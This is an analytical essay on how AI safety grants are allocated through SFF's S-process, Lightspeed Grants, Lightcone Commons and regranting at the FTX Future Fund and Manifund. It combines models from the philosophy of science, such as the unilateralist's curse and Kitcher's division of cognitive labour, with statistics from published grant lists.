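Applicants who agree to a matching grant get a boost from the algorithm, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counts the outside donations as part of what its own money achieves. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the aims include deferring partly to other donors on how much a grantee should receive and diversifying the funding of causes that SFF has traditionally supported.

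Pledges may well attract more donors without funding more kinds of work, since they suit organisations that already have a following. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, took $1.39m of its $1.61m as a pledge in 2025. If R3 were T's only supporter, T would struggle to do the same, and would have to give up the boost or risk failing to claim the money. MIRI's case also shows that pledges depend on popularity with donors rather than on mainstream views, since it has a loyal public despite its unorthodox opinions.

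The boost also assumes that the match changes what other donors do. If they would have given to the applicant anyway, SFF is wrongly counting their money as a result of its match. A grantee who had received a pledge commented in 2026 that much matching "isn't really counterfactual".

### Objections and the donor's last word

Recommenders cannot veto each other's choices, but those who object strongly to a grant can publicly disendorse it. SFF marks each disendorsement with an asterisk beside the recipient's name. In 2024, two recommenders disendorsed a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which still received $119,000, all from the freedom track. Two recommenders also objected to a $667,000 grant to the company Ovelle Bio in 2025.

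This is strong evidence that the champion rule operates in practice, since a committee that needed consensus would probably have rejected both grants. The asterisks may discourage recommenders from championing grants that colleagues will denounce in public, but SFF's lists contain very few asterisks, and the second round of 2023 had none.

The donor has more influence than any recommender. Tallinn sets each person's share, adjusts the final amounts and can also fund things the process did not favour. Before the second round of 2023 finished, he gave $1m to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The round then recommended $223,000 for the group.

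These powers can help or hurt an unusual project. A donor who likes R3's judgement can increase T's grant by giving R3 a larger share, while a donor who dislikes T can reduce R3's share or remove the grant at the end. Because Tallinn provided all the money in 2024 and 2025, the S-process in those years was a way for him to consult twelve people, with a strong default of following their advice.

In 2024 SFF also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants on its own initiative, without applications. This may reach people who would never have applied, but the committee has to know about them first.

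### Rounds for a single theme

SFF planned to distribute $2m to $4m in each of its 2026 theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each theme round has its own recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, who consider only applications to that round. This separates theme rounds more strictly than tracks. A climate group competes only with other projects in its theme, so it does not have to persuade someone who mainly cares about AI that its work is the best remaining use of $1,000.

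SFF's organisers chose the themes, so the variety comes from their decision rather than from disagreement among recommenders. Theme applicants also still have to pass the speculation gate by persuading one of the existing speculators before any specialist sees the proposal. The speculators SFF names are mostly known for work on AI. Speculators can move an application to a theme round where they think it has a better chance.

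SFF used the same device within AI safety in an earlier round, held in 2024, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips that could help enforce rules on how people use the chips. SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the total as $4.1m. Setting money aside like this can support a young agenda more reliably than hoping a recommender will champion it, but someone has to choose the agenda centrally.

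### Lightspeed Grants

In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped develop SFF's software, ran its own version of the process under the name Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn was again the main donor. Lightcone and the donors together chose about five evaluators, who considered requests from $5,000 to $5m. The organisers wanted an application to take only an hour or two, and they accepted individuals without a charity behind them. Most applicants could expect an answer within 60 days. Those who asked for a faster decision could get one in 14 days from people with budgets in SFF's speculation scheme.

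Lightspeed replaced turn-taking with cost-sharing. The software first worked out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part. When several evaluators had chosen to fund the same dollars of a project, it charged each an equal share and refunded the rest. The evaluators then spent their refunds on their next choices, and the software repeated the calculation until the refunds were close to zero.

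In the example with M and T, bill-splitting produces the same grants as turn-taking. The results differ when evaluators rank a shared choice differently. Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each and a project called P needs $60,000. Two of them rank P first. The third ranks it second, behind another project that also needs $60,000. Under turn-taking, the first two give P $30,000 each, which fills its budget before the third evaluator gets to it. The third evaluator pays nothing for P and has $40,000 left for their next choice. Under bill-splitting, all three pay $20,000 for P, and the third evaluator has $20,000 left.

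Bill-splitting leaves the same total for other projects, but moves some of it from the evaluator with the different first choice to the two who agreed. But it is fairer, since the third evaluator also wanted P. Neither method stops an evaluator from leaving out a project in the hope that others will pay for it.

Lightspeed and SFF had similar applicants in 2023, so they settled the Lightspeed grants first and entered the amounts into SFF's calculation. Marginal value curves make this simple. If Lightspeed had already given M $100,000, R1 would value the next dollar to M at 7.5 instead of 10. This prevents accidental double funding and leaves more for applicants who have received nothing yet.

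### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and co-designed SFF's speculation scheme, opened a larger successor in July 2026. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). He expected the first round to distribute about $20m, with decisions by 23 October and a new round every three months.

Each evaluator submits a "funding order", which says where money should go first, at what point the next project becomes an equally good use of it, and so on. Funders who follow evaluators rank those evaluators in the same way. Splitting costs proportionally is close to Lightspeed's method, except that a funder with twice as much money pays twice the share.

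Commons drops several of the features that SFF added to the S-process. The main differences are these:

| | SFF, 2025–26 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Speculation grant, with rare exceptions | Open |
| Reading | Recommenders skim every application | Evaluators choose what to read |
| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| Tracks and theme rounds | Yes | No |
| Matching pledges | Boost from the algorithm | No special treatment |
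| Control over a grant | Donors can make final adjustments | Each funder controls only their own money |

Removing the entry gate should help applicants who are unknown to SFF's speculators. Letting evaluators specialise may help too, since someone who understands agent foundations can concentrate on that and ignore the rest. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make, so a project needs only one of them to believe in it. Lightcone can refuse to process a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly.

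Some filtering is likely to return through staff ratings. Habryka hopes for thousands of applications, more than any evaluator can study. Lightcone's staff read each one as it arrives and rate it from one to five stars. An evaluator with 20 or 30 hours for a round may well start with the highest-rated proposals. In SFF's process, at least one recommender normally investigates every application in a round, but in Commons a proposal with a low rating might get no further attention. One commenter on the launch asked whether the staff's own criteria would end up determining where the money goes.

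Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, and Lightcone adds a platform fee of 3 per cent. If funders direct $3m through one evaluator, that person earns $60,000 and Lightcone charges $90,000, though large funders pay lower rates. The payment makes it easier for people without a salary from an AI safety organisation to take part. It also gives evaluators a reason to attract as much money as possible, and it doesn't depend on how the grants turn out. An evaluator with strange opinions can earn a lot if one rich funder shares them, but others may earn more by recommending what most funders already like.

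Habryka estimates that a funder without a trusted evaluator needs about 10 hours to choose an evaluator, or about 50 hours to pick projects directly. Most funders will probably follow evaluators, and well-known evaluators have an advantage. Four of the seven people he listed as confirmed for the first round also appear on SFF's public list of speculators: Habryka himself, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president.

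The money comes from a few more people than SFF's did in 2025. Tallinn offered $10m on condition that others gave another $10m, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5m. Together, their contributions made up roughly 60 per cent of the tentative total. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both central funders, planned to give about $2m each. Caleb Parikh, the head of both funds, was one of the seven evaluators.

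Commons lets any funder bring their own evaluator without needing Habryka's approval. In the S-process, T depends on Tallinn putting someone like R3 on the panel, whereas in Commons a single donor who trusts R3 can supply both the evaluator and the money.

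## What theory says about spreading decisions over many people

Under regranting, the S-process and Lightcone Commons, one enthusiast is often enough to get a project funded. The basic argument for all these schemes is that the more people who can approve funding on their own, the more likely an unusual project is to reach someone who will. How much more likely depends on how much those people differ from one another.

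### Independent opinions

Suppose ten regrantors look at an unusual project, and each has a 0.1 probability of funding it. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

A single decider with the same tastes would fund the project 10 per cent of the time. A committee that needed six votes out of ten would fund it about one time in 7,000, unless discussion changed some minds.

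If all ten take their opinion from the same friend or online forum, they will all say yes or all say no, and the chance of at least one yes falls back to 10 per cent. If they share one opinion on half of all projects and judge the rest separately, the chance is the average of 65 and 10, or about 38 per cent. The table gives this chance for panels of different sizes.

| Deciders | Always independent | One shared opinion half the time | Always one shared opinion |
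|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 55% | 10% |

Five people who always judge independently do slightly better than ten who share an opinion half the time. A donor may get less variety by appointing a hundred people from one social circle than by appointing ten from several.

It also matters whether the deciders differ by chance or by conviction. A neglected agenda is more likely to get funded if one decider is committed to it than if several generalists are open to it. Suppose nine of the ten each have a 0.05 probability of funding the project and the tenth has a probability of 0.55. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one yes rises to 72 per cent. In the extreme case, where nine would never fund the project and one always would, a yes is certain.

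Much therefore depends on whoever selects the deciders. Donors tend to appoint people they already know and trust, and those people often know and trust each other. The calculation also leaves out money. As the example with M and T showed, a champion has to prefer the project to everything else they could fund.

### When the enthusiast is wrong

The same formula applies to bad projects. If each of ten regrantors has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them funds it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a simple model of it.

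In the model, N people can each take some action whose true value is V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each acts if their own estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Take errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an action with a value of −1. One person working alone would take the action 16 per cent of the time. With four people the chance is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

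Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate is right. But the most optimistic person decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. His decision was enough, even though many other people could have released rabbits and did not.

Most failed grants are much less serious than that. A research project that leads nowhere wastes money and some people's time. The curse matters more when a grant can hurt people who had no part in the decision, for example if it leads to the publication of a dangerous technique or discredits AI safety with legislators.

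A rough calculation shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose a fraction g of unusual proposals are good, each good one brings a benefit B, and each bad one does damage D. If deciders can't tell them apart at all, going from one decider to ten independent ones raises the chance of funding every proposal by 55 percentage points. The average gain per proposal is then

0.55 × (g × B − (1 − g) × D).

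If one proposal in five is good, the benefit of a good one has to be more than four times the damage from a bad one for funding to do more good than harm on average. That is easy to believe when the only damage is a wasted $50,000, and much harder when the damage could be permanent. Deciders who can tell good proposals from bad ones, even slightly, improve the odds.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. The group can share its information and talk. Individuals can discount their own enthusiasm, reasoning that their yes matters only if everyone else has said no. Or they can keep their own beliefs but defer to a vote, an institution or one designated person.

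The second remedy is the easiest to apply to regranting because it requires no meeting. In one version of the model, with values also drawn from a normal distribution, the best rule is for each of four people to act only when their own estimate of the action's value exceeds 1, instead of 0. For an action worth −1, this cuts the chance that at least one person acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. For an action worth +1, the chance falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

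However, that works only if the regrantor knows how many others have considered the project. Someone who has found an unknown doctoral student may be the only person able to fund her. In that case there is no curse, and a regrantor who applied the four-person rule would fund a project worth +1 only half the time, instead of 84 per cent of the time. The discount makes more sense for a proposal that every other funder has refused, since each refusal is some evidence against it. Regrantors attract such proposals, so they should probably ask applicants who else has turned them down.

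Voting has a different weakness, which is that it depends on people making independent errors. The model assumes they do, so the errors tend to cancel out. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues, imagines that 90 per cent of a population take their opinions from one guru. An action the guru likes would then seem to have broad support, even though the support reflects one person's judgement. If most AI safety grantmakers formed their views in the same few places, a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than the same vote among people who formed their views independently.

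Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member of a group can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten people each hold a veto and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting to a good project, they will block it 65 per cent of the time.

The FTX Future Fund let many regrantors recommend grants but gave its own staff a veto. Suppose the staff stop 80 per cent of the harmful projects that regrantors propose and 30 per cent of the good unusual ones. The chance of funding then falls from 65 to 13 per cent for a harmful project and to 46 per cent for a good unusual one. But if the staff mistake unfamiliarity for danger and stop 80 per cent of both, a good unusual project also has a 13 per cent chance, hardly better than the 10 per cent it would have with a single decider. A central veto can therefore restore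 most of a single decider's bias against unusual projects, even if the staff mean only to prevent harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the general case for conformity. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and that a further rule against it would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, and that the curse may have partly offset a tendency to defer too much. They suspect that this tendency is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality.

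When one central funder supplies most of the money, an applicant whose ideas its staff dislike starts at a large disadvantage. AI safety funding probably still has some of this problem. A modest number of independent grantmakers should correct more mistakes than they cause, as long as someone checks for the few grants that could seriously harm others.

### Planners, prize-seekers and explorers

Probability alone doesn't determine how much money each agenda should get. Philosophers of science have studied the similar question of whether researchers spread themselves across projects better when they choose their own than when a planner assigns them.

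Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all agree that method 1 is more promising. If each chemist sensibly picks method 1, nobody tries method 2, and the whole community fails if method 1 is wrong.

Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people working on it, n, but with diminishing returns:

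p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. For simplicity, he assumes that at most one of the methods can work. With N chemists in total, the best number to assign to method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the best split is roughly 53 to 47, which gives an 89 per cent chance of success. Putting all 100 on the better method gives a 60 per cent chance.

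Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Method 2 is less likely to succeed, but its users have fewer rivals, so some chemists switch to it. They stop switching when about 68 are on method 1 and 32 on method 2, and the community's chance of success is again about 89 per cent. A community of selfish people can do much better than a community of high-minded people who all follow the same evidence.

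A planner who knew both methods' prospects would choose a 53 to 47 split, and no other split does better, so none of this shows that individuals beat a planner. The model gives a reason not to put everything into the top-ranked agenda, but a central funder can also split its money. The case for delegation has to be that the planner knows too little, or that its staff find it hard to back ideas they don't believe in.

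Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people before they make much progress. A large community can then get stuck on one method, because a person who switches to another alone achieves almost nothing and has little chance of the prize. His remedy is laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once. Small regranting budgets may have the same weakness. Twenty regrantors with $50,000 each can support individual researchers, but an agenda that needs a team of eight may need one person with $1m, or several regrantors who agree to act together.

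Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends the idea, arguing that giving all the credit to the first discoverer divides effort efficiently in some situations. Both models assume that scientists know what everyone else is doing and agree on each project's prospects.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped these assumptions one at a time. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When every scientist could see all the others' choices, they divided themselves well between the projects. Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced how far each scientist could see from 24 units, which covered everyone, to 1. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one, because each scientist saw few others on the easier project and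 overestimated how much they could add to it.

Disagreement about the projects' difficulty caused smaller errors. With 500 scientists, up to 12 per cent chose the wrong project, always the easier one. With only 50, about 17 per cent wrongly chose the harder project. Panels of ten or twelve grantmakers are smaller still, so we can't infer from the model which way they would err.

The result about visibility is more useful. People who decide separately need to know what the others have funded, or they may all support the same obvious project. The S-process handles this well, because where a recommender's next dollar goes depends on what applicants have already received from everyone. Manifund's public grant pages also help. The Future Fund's secrecy may have made the problem worse, unless its regrantors told each other what they were funding.

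A second family of models treats a research topic as a landscape in which each location is an approach, similar approaches lie close together, and height represents how important a scientist's findings there would be. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compared "followers", who prefer approaches that others have tried, with "mavericks", who avoid them. Followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, while mavericks did far better. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

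Part of the mavericks' advantage, which seems to support funding unusual people, was an artefact of comparing them with very poor search strategies. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found programming errors in two of the three strategies. Groups of ten scientists who ignored each other had taken 6,075 steps on average to find both of the landscape's peaks, while groups that wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, needed 249. They concluded that the value of dividing labour depends on features of the landscape that scientists may be unable to know.

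In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributed the finding that everyone should be a maverick to implausible assumptions. In her own landscape model, a mixture of explorers and followers helps, but not under all conditions. So theory supports having some explorers but doesn't reliably show how many.

None of those models includes a funder. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin added a central funder to the landscape and simulated 50 years of research, with grants lasting two to seven years. The funder could choose the most promising proposals, but could judge only those close to work that scientists had already done. Avin compared this with a lottery among all applicants, and with a mixed system that gave half the money by merit and half by lottery to proposals the funder could not judge.

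On large landscapes, the lottery beat selection by merit when the funder could see two or three steps from existing work. Avin considers that range realistic because there is evidence that reviewers mark down very novel proposals. Merit selection improved as the funder could see further, but the mixed system still did better at four or five steps. In a simple version of the model, a funder who could see the current value of every project did best. Once discoveries could raise or lower the value of other projects, even that funder did only about as well as the lottery.

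Unlike a lottery, regrantors choose people they know and ideas they like. In Avin's terms, regrantors with unusual contacts let the funder see more of the landscape, and they may support work the funder cannot see at all. Regrantors who read the same papers and attend the same events as the central staff see the same part of the landscape, so they add little. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model, but this one does show that what matters is how much of the landscape the central funder cannot judge. In a young field with few established results, that is probably quite a lot.

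### Guessing what the centre will like

Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out across methods because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize with a crowded one. A grantmaker whose reward depends on central approval instead has an incentive to fund the crowded agenda, because it is usually the one that the central staff already like.

The FTX Future Fund's bonus for projects that its own staff later financed had this problem. Suppose the bonus was $5,000 and a regrantor was choosing between a conventional project, which the staff had a 60% chance of financing later, and a strange one, which had a 10% chance. The expected bonus would be $3,000 for the conventional project and $500 for the strange one, so a regrantor who believed in the strange project would give up $2,500 in expected bonus by choosing it.

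This is a sensible way to reward regrantors for finding good projects before the staff do, which is the kind of widening that the first section called discovery. But it discourages them from disagreeing with the staff, because they earn nothing extra for a good project that the staff never come to appreciate.

Delaying the later judgement could soften this. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that reviewing work after scientists have done it favours riskier questions. A reviewer can recognise a striking result from a strange project without having believed in the project beforehand. If the Future Fund's staff had waited several years before deciding on the bonus, they might have rewarded foresight instead of agreement. The programme lasted less than a year, so few of its projects could have shown results before it ended.

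Speculation grants raise the same issue with budgets instead of pay, since the refilling of a grantor's budget depends on the next round's recommenders. They judge a grant after it is made but often before the work is finished, so their judgement is largely a second opinion on the same proposal.

Suppose a speculator makes a $50,000 grant to an unusual group. If the next panel includes an enthusiast, the grant is valued at $40,000 and the speculator gets back three times that, or $120,000. Without an enthusiast, the grant is valued at $5,000 and the speculator gets back $15,000. The speculator breaks even on average if the panel has a one in three chance of including an enthusiast.

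The multiplier of three allows more freedom than the Future Fund's bonus did. One $50,000 grant that the recommenders value in full brings back $150,000, which pays for that grant and two more of the same size that they consider worthless. A speculator can therefore use popular grants to subsidise strange ones. Speculators who do this give up some future influence, because their budget would grow if they made only popular grants.

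Recommenders in the S-process have to please the donor, who sets their shares of the money. Habryka defended this arrangement in a recorded conversation with Chen, arguing that the donor should decide last because recommenders can otherwise game the system by ranking an organisation low when they expect others to fund it. A donor who inspects their reasoning can catch this, but the inspection also gives recommenders a reason to avoid grants that would be hard to explain.

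A funder who wanted disagreement could pay for it directly, for example by giving a larger reward for funding a successful project that nobody else had backed. This would bring regranting closer to Kitcher's prize, but it would also worsen the unilateralist's curse by encouraging people to fund what everyone else had rejected.

### Foundations against the S-process

Habryka's plans for Lightcone Commons led to a more practical argument in 2026. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* lists things that are easier to do through a foundation than through the S-process, where the foundation receives money and general directions from a donor and then decides on the details. Its writer had some experience of SFF, blamed most of SFF's problems on poor execution, and was tentatively excited about Habryka's new system.

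One criticism in the essay is that SFF has no institutional memory, because it starts again each year with new recommenders. According to a reply, this is an overstatement, because SFF usually has 6 to 12 recommenders, of whom 3 to 6 have served before, and its paid staff and speculators also provide continuity. Habryka thought an S-process could do much better than Coefficient Giving at institutional knowledge, but admitted that this was "pretty unproven".

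Whether a neglected agenda keeps its early support may depend on continuity between funding rounds. Suppose an agenda needs money in several successive rounds, and each round has a fresh panel of ten independent people, each with a 0.1 probability of backing it. The chance that at least one of them backs it is about 0.65 in a single round, about 28 per cent for three rounds in a row, and 12 per cent for five. A foundation that had only a 10 per cent chance of saying yes at the start, but always renewed its grants, would be almost as likely to fund the agenda for all five rounds. Returning recommenders improve the odds of continued support in the S-process, especially if the agenda's champion is one of them.

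In Avin's simulations, the funding methods that renewed the most grants produced the least progress in the long run, because newcomers explored more. But the simulations left out the skills, equipment and stable careers that continuous funding builds up. A funder that habitually renews grants helps the agendas it has already accepted and leaves less money for others.

A foundation can also steer its grantees and plan with other people more easily. It can offer money on condition that an organisation does something or stops doing it. An SFF recommender can only express a wish, and the organisation doesn't know whether that person will have any influence next year. The essay also argues that a permanent staff can pledge future support, or at least tell grantees what to expect. This predictability should help two funders share the cost of a project over several years.

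A funder that steers research can increase or reduce its variety. One commenter pointed out that a foundation that wants a new agenda to exist can look for people to work on it, whereas a recommender with a three-month appointment has to choose among the people who apply. Another cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology by spending a great deal of money, recruiting people and building institutions. But a funder with that much influence can also push many grantees towards its own idea of the problem.

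One of the commenters had tried this kind of active grantmaking in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. Each grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, much of which could be wasted without a firm budget. Speculators and regrantors can do some of the same work because they have their own budgets, though the commenter thought those budgets were too small for biology.

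The writer is less sure that foundations have the advantage on adverse selection. An S-process can include safeguards against the unilateralist's curse, and the writer generally likes funding the best projects from each of several perspectives. An excellent foundation would do that too, but the writer accepts that bureaucracies tend to become cautious and settle on one point of view. Kitcher's model showed the same gap between what a planner could do and what a real staff is likely to do.

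Habryka's main objection to foundations is the power their staff hold. He told Chen that rich donors have to hand a fortune to people whose work is very hard to check and who can benefit from telling donors what they want to hear. He predicted that Anthropic employees who give through professional advisers will later discover that the advisers left out many possible grants for fear that donors would find them weird. If he is right, unusual projects suffer most, and donors don't know at the time that they had a choice.

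The essay's writer doubted that the S-process solves this. Recommenders also want to say things that donors like, and they may feel more pressure to do so because they openly compete for the donor's money. Habryka replied that the process produces criticism. Colleagues at a foundation share a reputation, so they tend not to disagree in front of the donor, whereas recommenders with different worldviews can criticise each other's evaluations while the donor watches. This seems right if their worldviews really do differ, but recommenders who are friends, or who expect to apply to each other for money, have reasons to hold back.

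The two sides also disagree about expertise. The essay says SFF makes worse decisions because few of its recommenders have experience as grantmakers, and suggests adding some professionals to the panel. Habryka told Chen he doesn't believe in grantmaking as a specialised career, because people who only make grants lose touch with the work. He thought Coefficient Giving had done better when many of its grantmakers were also part-time researchers who published their ideas.

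His harshest criticism of the S-process was of the people who run SFF. He said they blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations during the 2026 round. About 25 organisations had expected money through the normal process, and he guessed that the decision delayed between $3m and $10m in grants. Speculators could not support those groups until the main round, no matter how many wanted to.

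## What the grant lists show

All three schemes have published grants, so outsiders can check how widely their deciders spread the money. The table covers the FTX Future Fund's regrants up to mid-June 2022, the Manifund cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, and the S-process rounds of 2024 and 2025. Several Manifund regrantors often funded the same project, so the Manifund column counts everything a project received as one award.

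| | Future Fund regrants | Manifund, 2025 cycle | SFF, 2024 | SFF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $31m | $2.0m | $19.0m | $34.3m |
| Awards | 168 | 88 | 80 | 88 |
| Average award | $185,000 | $23,000 | $238,000 | $390,000 |
| Median award | under $50,000 | about $7,500 | about $144,000 | about $240,000 |
| Awards under $50,000 | 65% | 89% | 15% | 6% |
| Ten largest awards' share of the money | 74% (eleven largest) | 61% | 41% | 38% |

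SFF and Manifund each funded 88 recipients in the latest period covered for each, but Manifund's money was far more concentrated. Its largest recipient took 18 per cent of the total, compared with 6 per cent at SFF. Applying the effective-number formula to recipients instead of agendas gives an effective number of about 43 recipients for SFF and 16 for Manifund. This is partly because the S-process moves on to another applicant once the next dollar would do more good there. Manifund's regrantors also made about a dozen gifts of roughly $500 or less, which add recipients but hardly any money.

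The schemes also differ greatly in size. Between 2023 and mid-2026, 22 Manifund regrantors made 331 grants worth $5.1m to 201 projects. The Future Fund's regrantors committed six times as much in under four months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has announced a total of about $146m for its rounds from 2019 to 2025, including $9.6m that Lightspeed Grants organised. Manifund's list is the best place to look for small, odd grants, but most of the delegated money went through SFF.

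### The Future Fund's regrants and its open call

The Future Fund's staff chose the winners of its open call, which had the same donor and goals as the regranting programme. This allows an unusually direct comparison of central and delegated decisions. The comparison is imperfect because anyone could apply to the open call, while regrantors looked mostly among people they could reach.

| | Regranting | Open call |
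|---|---|---|
| All grants | 168 ($31m) | 69 ($27m) |
| Artificial intelligence | 60 ($11m) | 15 ($5m) |
| Effective altruism | 41 ($7m) | 10 ($3m) |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 ($1m) | 16 ($12m) |
| Institutions for better knowledge and forecasting | 12 ($4m) | 9 ($3m) |
| Economic growth | 5 ($5m) | 1 (under $1m) |

Regrantors made 60 per cent of their grants in AI or in effective altruism itself, compared with 36 per cent in the open call. Across the Fund's eleven areas, the effective number of areas by count of grants is 4.8 for regranting and 6.5 for the open call. Regranting has the higher number by money, roughly 4.5 against 4, because the staff put so much of the open call's money into biological risk. These areas are causes, so the figures do not measure the range of agendas within AI. But appointing more than a hundred regrantors did not clearly produce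 a more varied set of grants than having a small staff read applications.

Nearly half of the $11m for AI went to Ought in a single $5m grant. Ought was a research organisation building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The Fund hoped this would help people supervise an AI system's reasoning step by step, instead of judging only its final answers. The other 59 AI grants totalled about $6m, an average of roughly $100,000 each. Without the Ought grant, AI's share of regranted money falls from 35 to 23 per cent, not far above its 19 per cent share in the open call.

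Many of the other AI regrants that the Fund described paid for training and prizes. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer programme to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students. Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Smaller sums paid for prizes at machine-learning conferences, including $50,000 for a contest to detect hidden behaviour planted in neural networks. Few of these grants backed a new idea of what the problem is, but grants like these bring people into the field, and some of them may later start their own research agendas.

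One of the larger grants for theory came from the open call. The staff gave $1.5m, close to a third of the open call's AI money, to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for research on alignment theory with students and collaborators. This grant shows that central staff could fund an unusual proposal when someone sent it to them. The Fund chose which examples to describe, so regrantors may have made theoretical grants that it left out.

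The number of regrantors also overstates how many people shaped the spending. More than half had granted nothing by mid-June, leaving perhaps fifty who had made a grant. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23m of the $31m. If each had one sponsor, at most eleven people directed about three-quarters of the money.

### Manifund's favourites and its small bets

Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen made the most grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, 68 of the 146, but gave only about 15 per cent of the money. Neel Nanda and Joel Becker gave the most money, about 40 per cent between them. Nanda gave about $450,000, nearly half of it to one organisation.

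The eight largest projects received $1.11m, or 56 per cent of the cycle's money.

| Project | Amount | Regrantors | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Research on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | A young AI safety research group |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Online forums and a conference venue |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Research events for newcomers |
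| Feature film | $100,000 | 2 | A cautionary tale about humans gradually losing influence to AI |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Interactive explainers and demonstrations |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | How AI systems should deal with agents they cannot affect or observe |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Support for new writers on AI |

Forethought is a clear case of regrantors agreeing. Nanda asked it to apply and gave $200,000. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and said its work had been among the biggest influences on his safety research. Three more regrantors added $65,000. The regrantors don't seem to have discovered an unknown project, but their grants may have paid for work that Forethought could not otherwise have afforded.

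By a count of the grant index, 63 of the 88 projects received money from a single regrantor, so most of Manifund's individual decisions followed the champion rule. Those projects got only about 35 per cent of the dollars. The rest went to projects with two or more backers, though in some cases one of them gave nearly all the money. Gavin Leech, for example, supplied $97,000 for the film and Chen added $3,000, which Chen called a small initial offer.

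Some of the grants look like support for neglected agendas. Thomas Larsen, Lauren Mangla and Kidd paid for the acausal research, which concerns how agents might cooperate or conflict by reasoning about each other, without contact. Larsen alone gave $40,000 to "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", a plan to build a model of the world that people could read and use separately from any AI agent. Richard Ngo gave $15,000 to a residency called Groundless Alignment and $5,000 to a seminar on ambitious approaches to alignment. Leech gave $10,000 for work on virtue ethics and how AI systems learn, and $25,000 to PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in biological and social systems as well as machines.

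These grants come to about $175,000, or 9 per cent of the cycle's total. Roughly $330,000 went to explaining AI to the public through the film, AI Digest, the blogging fellowship, journalism, a documentary, a musical, online videos and a TikTok channel. Sorting projects by title is crude, but it suggests that the regrantors spent more on unusual forms of public communication than on unusual safety ideas.

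The acausal project also shows why three supporters may not have formed their opinions independently. Larsen wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things. If Mangla and Kidd spoke to some of the same people, their grants mostly repeat the same judgement rather than confirm it. By December 2025, Mangla and Larsen were both working at the AI Futures Project.

Regrantors often funded work that extended their own. Becker, who works on testing AI models at METR, gave $72,000 to AI Digest partly because its demonstrations test AI systems beyond the limits of ordinary benchmarks. He also paid for a study of how well models carry out cyberattacks. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, funded two software libraries for interpretability and a workshop on applying it to vision models. Specialists can judge such projects quickly and well. But a scheme that relies on them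 will cover the agendas its regrantors come from, and other agendas will get funding only if one of those regrantors takes an interest.

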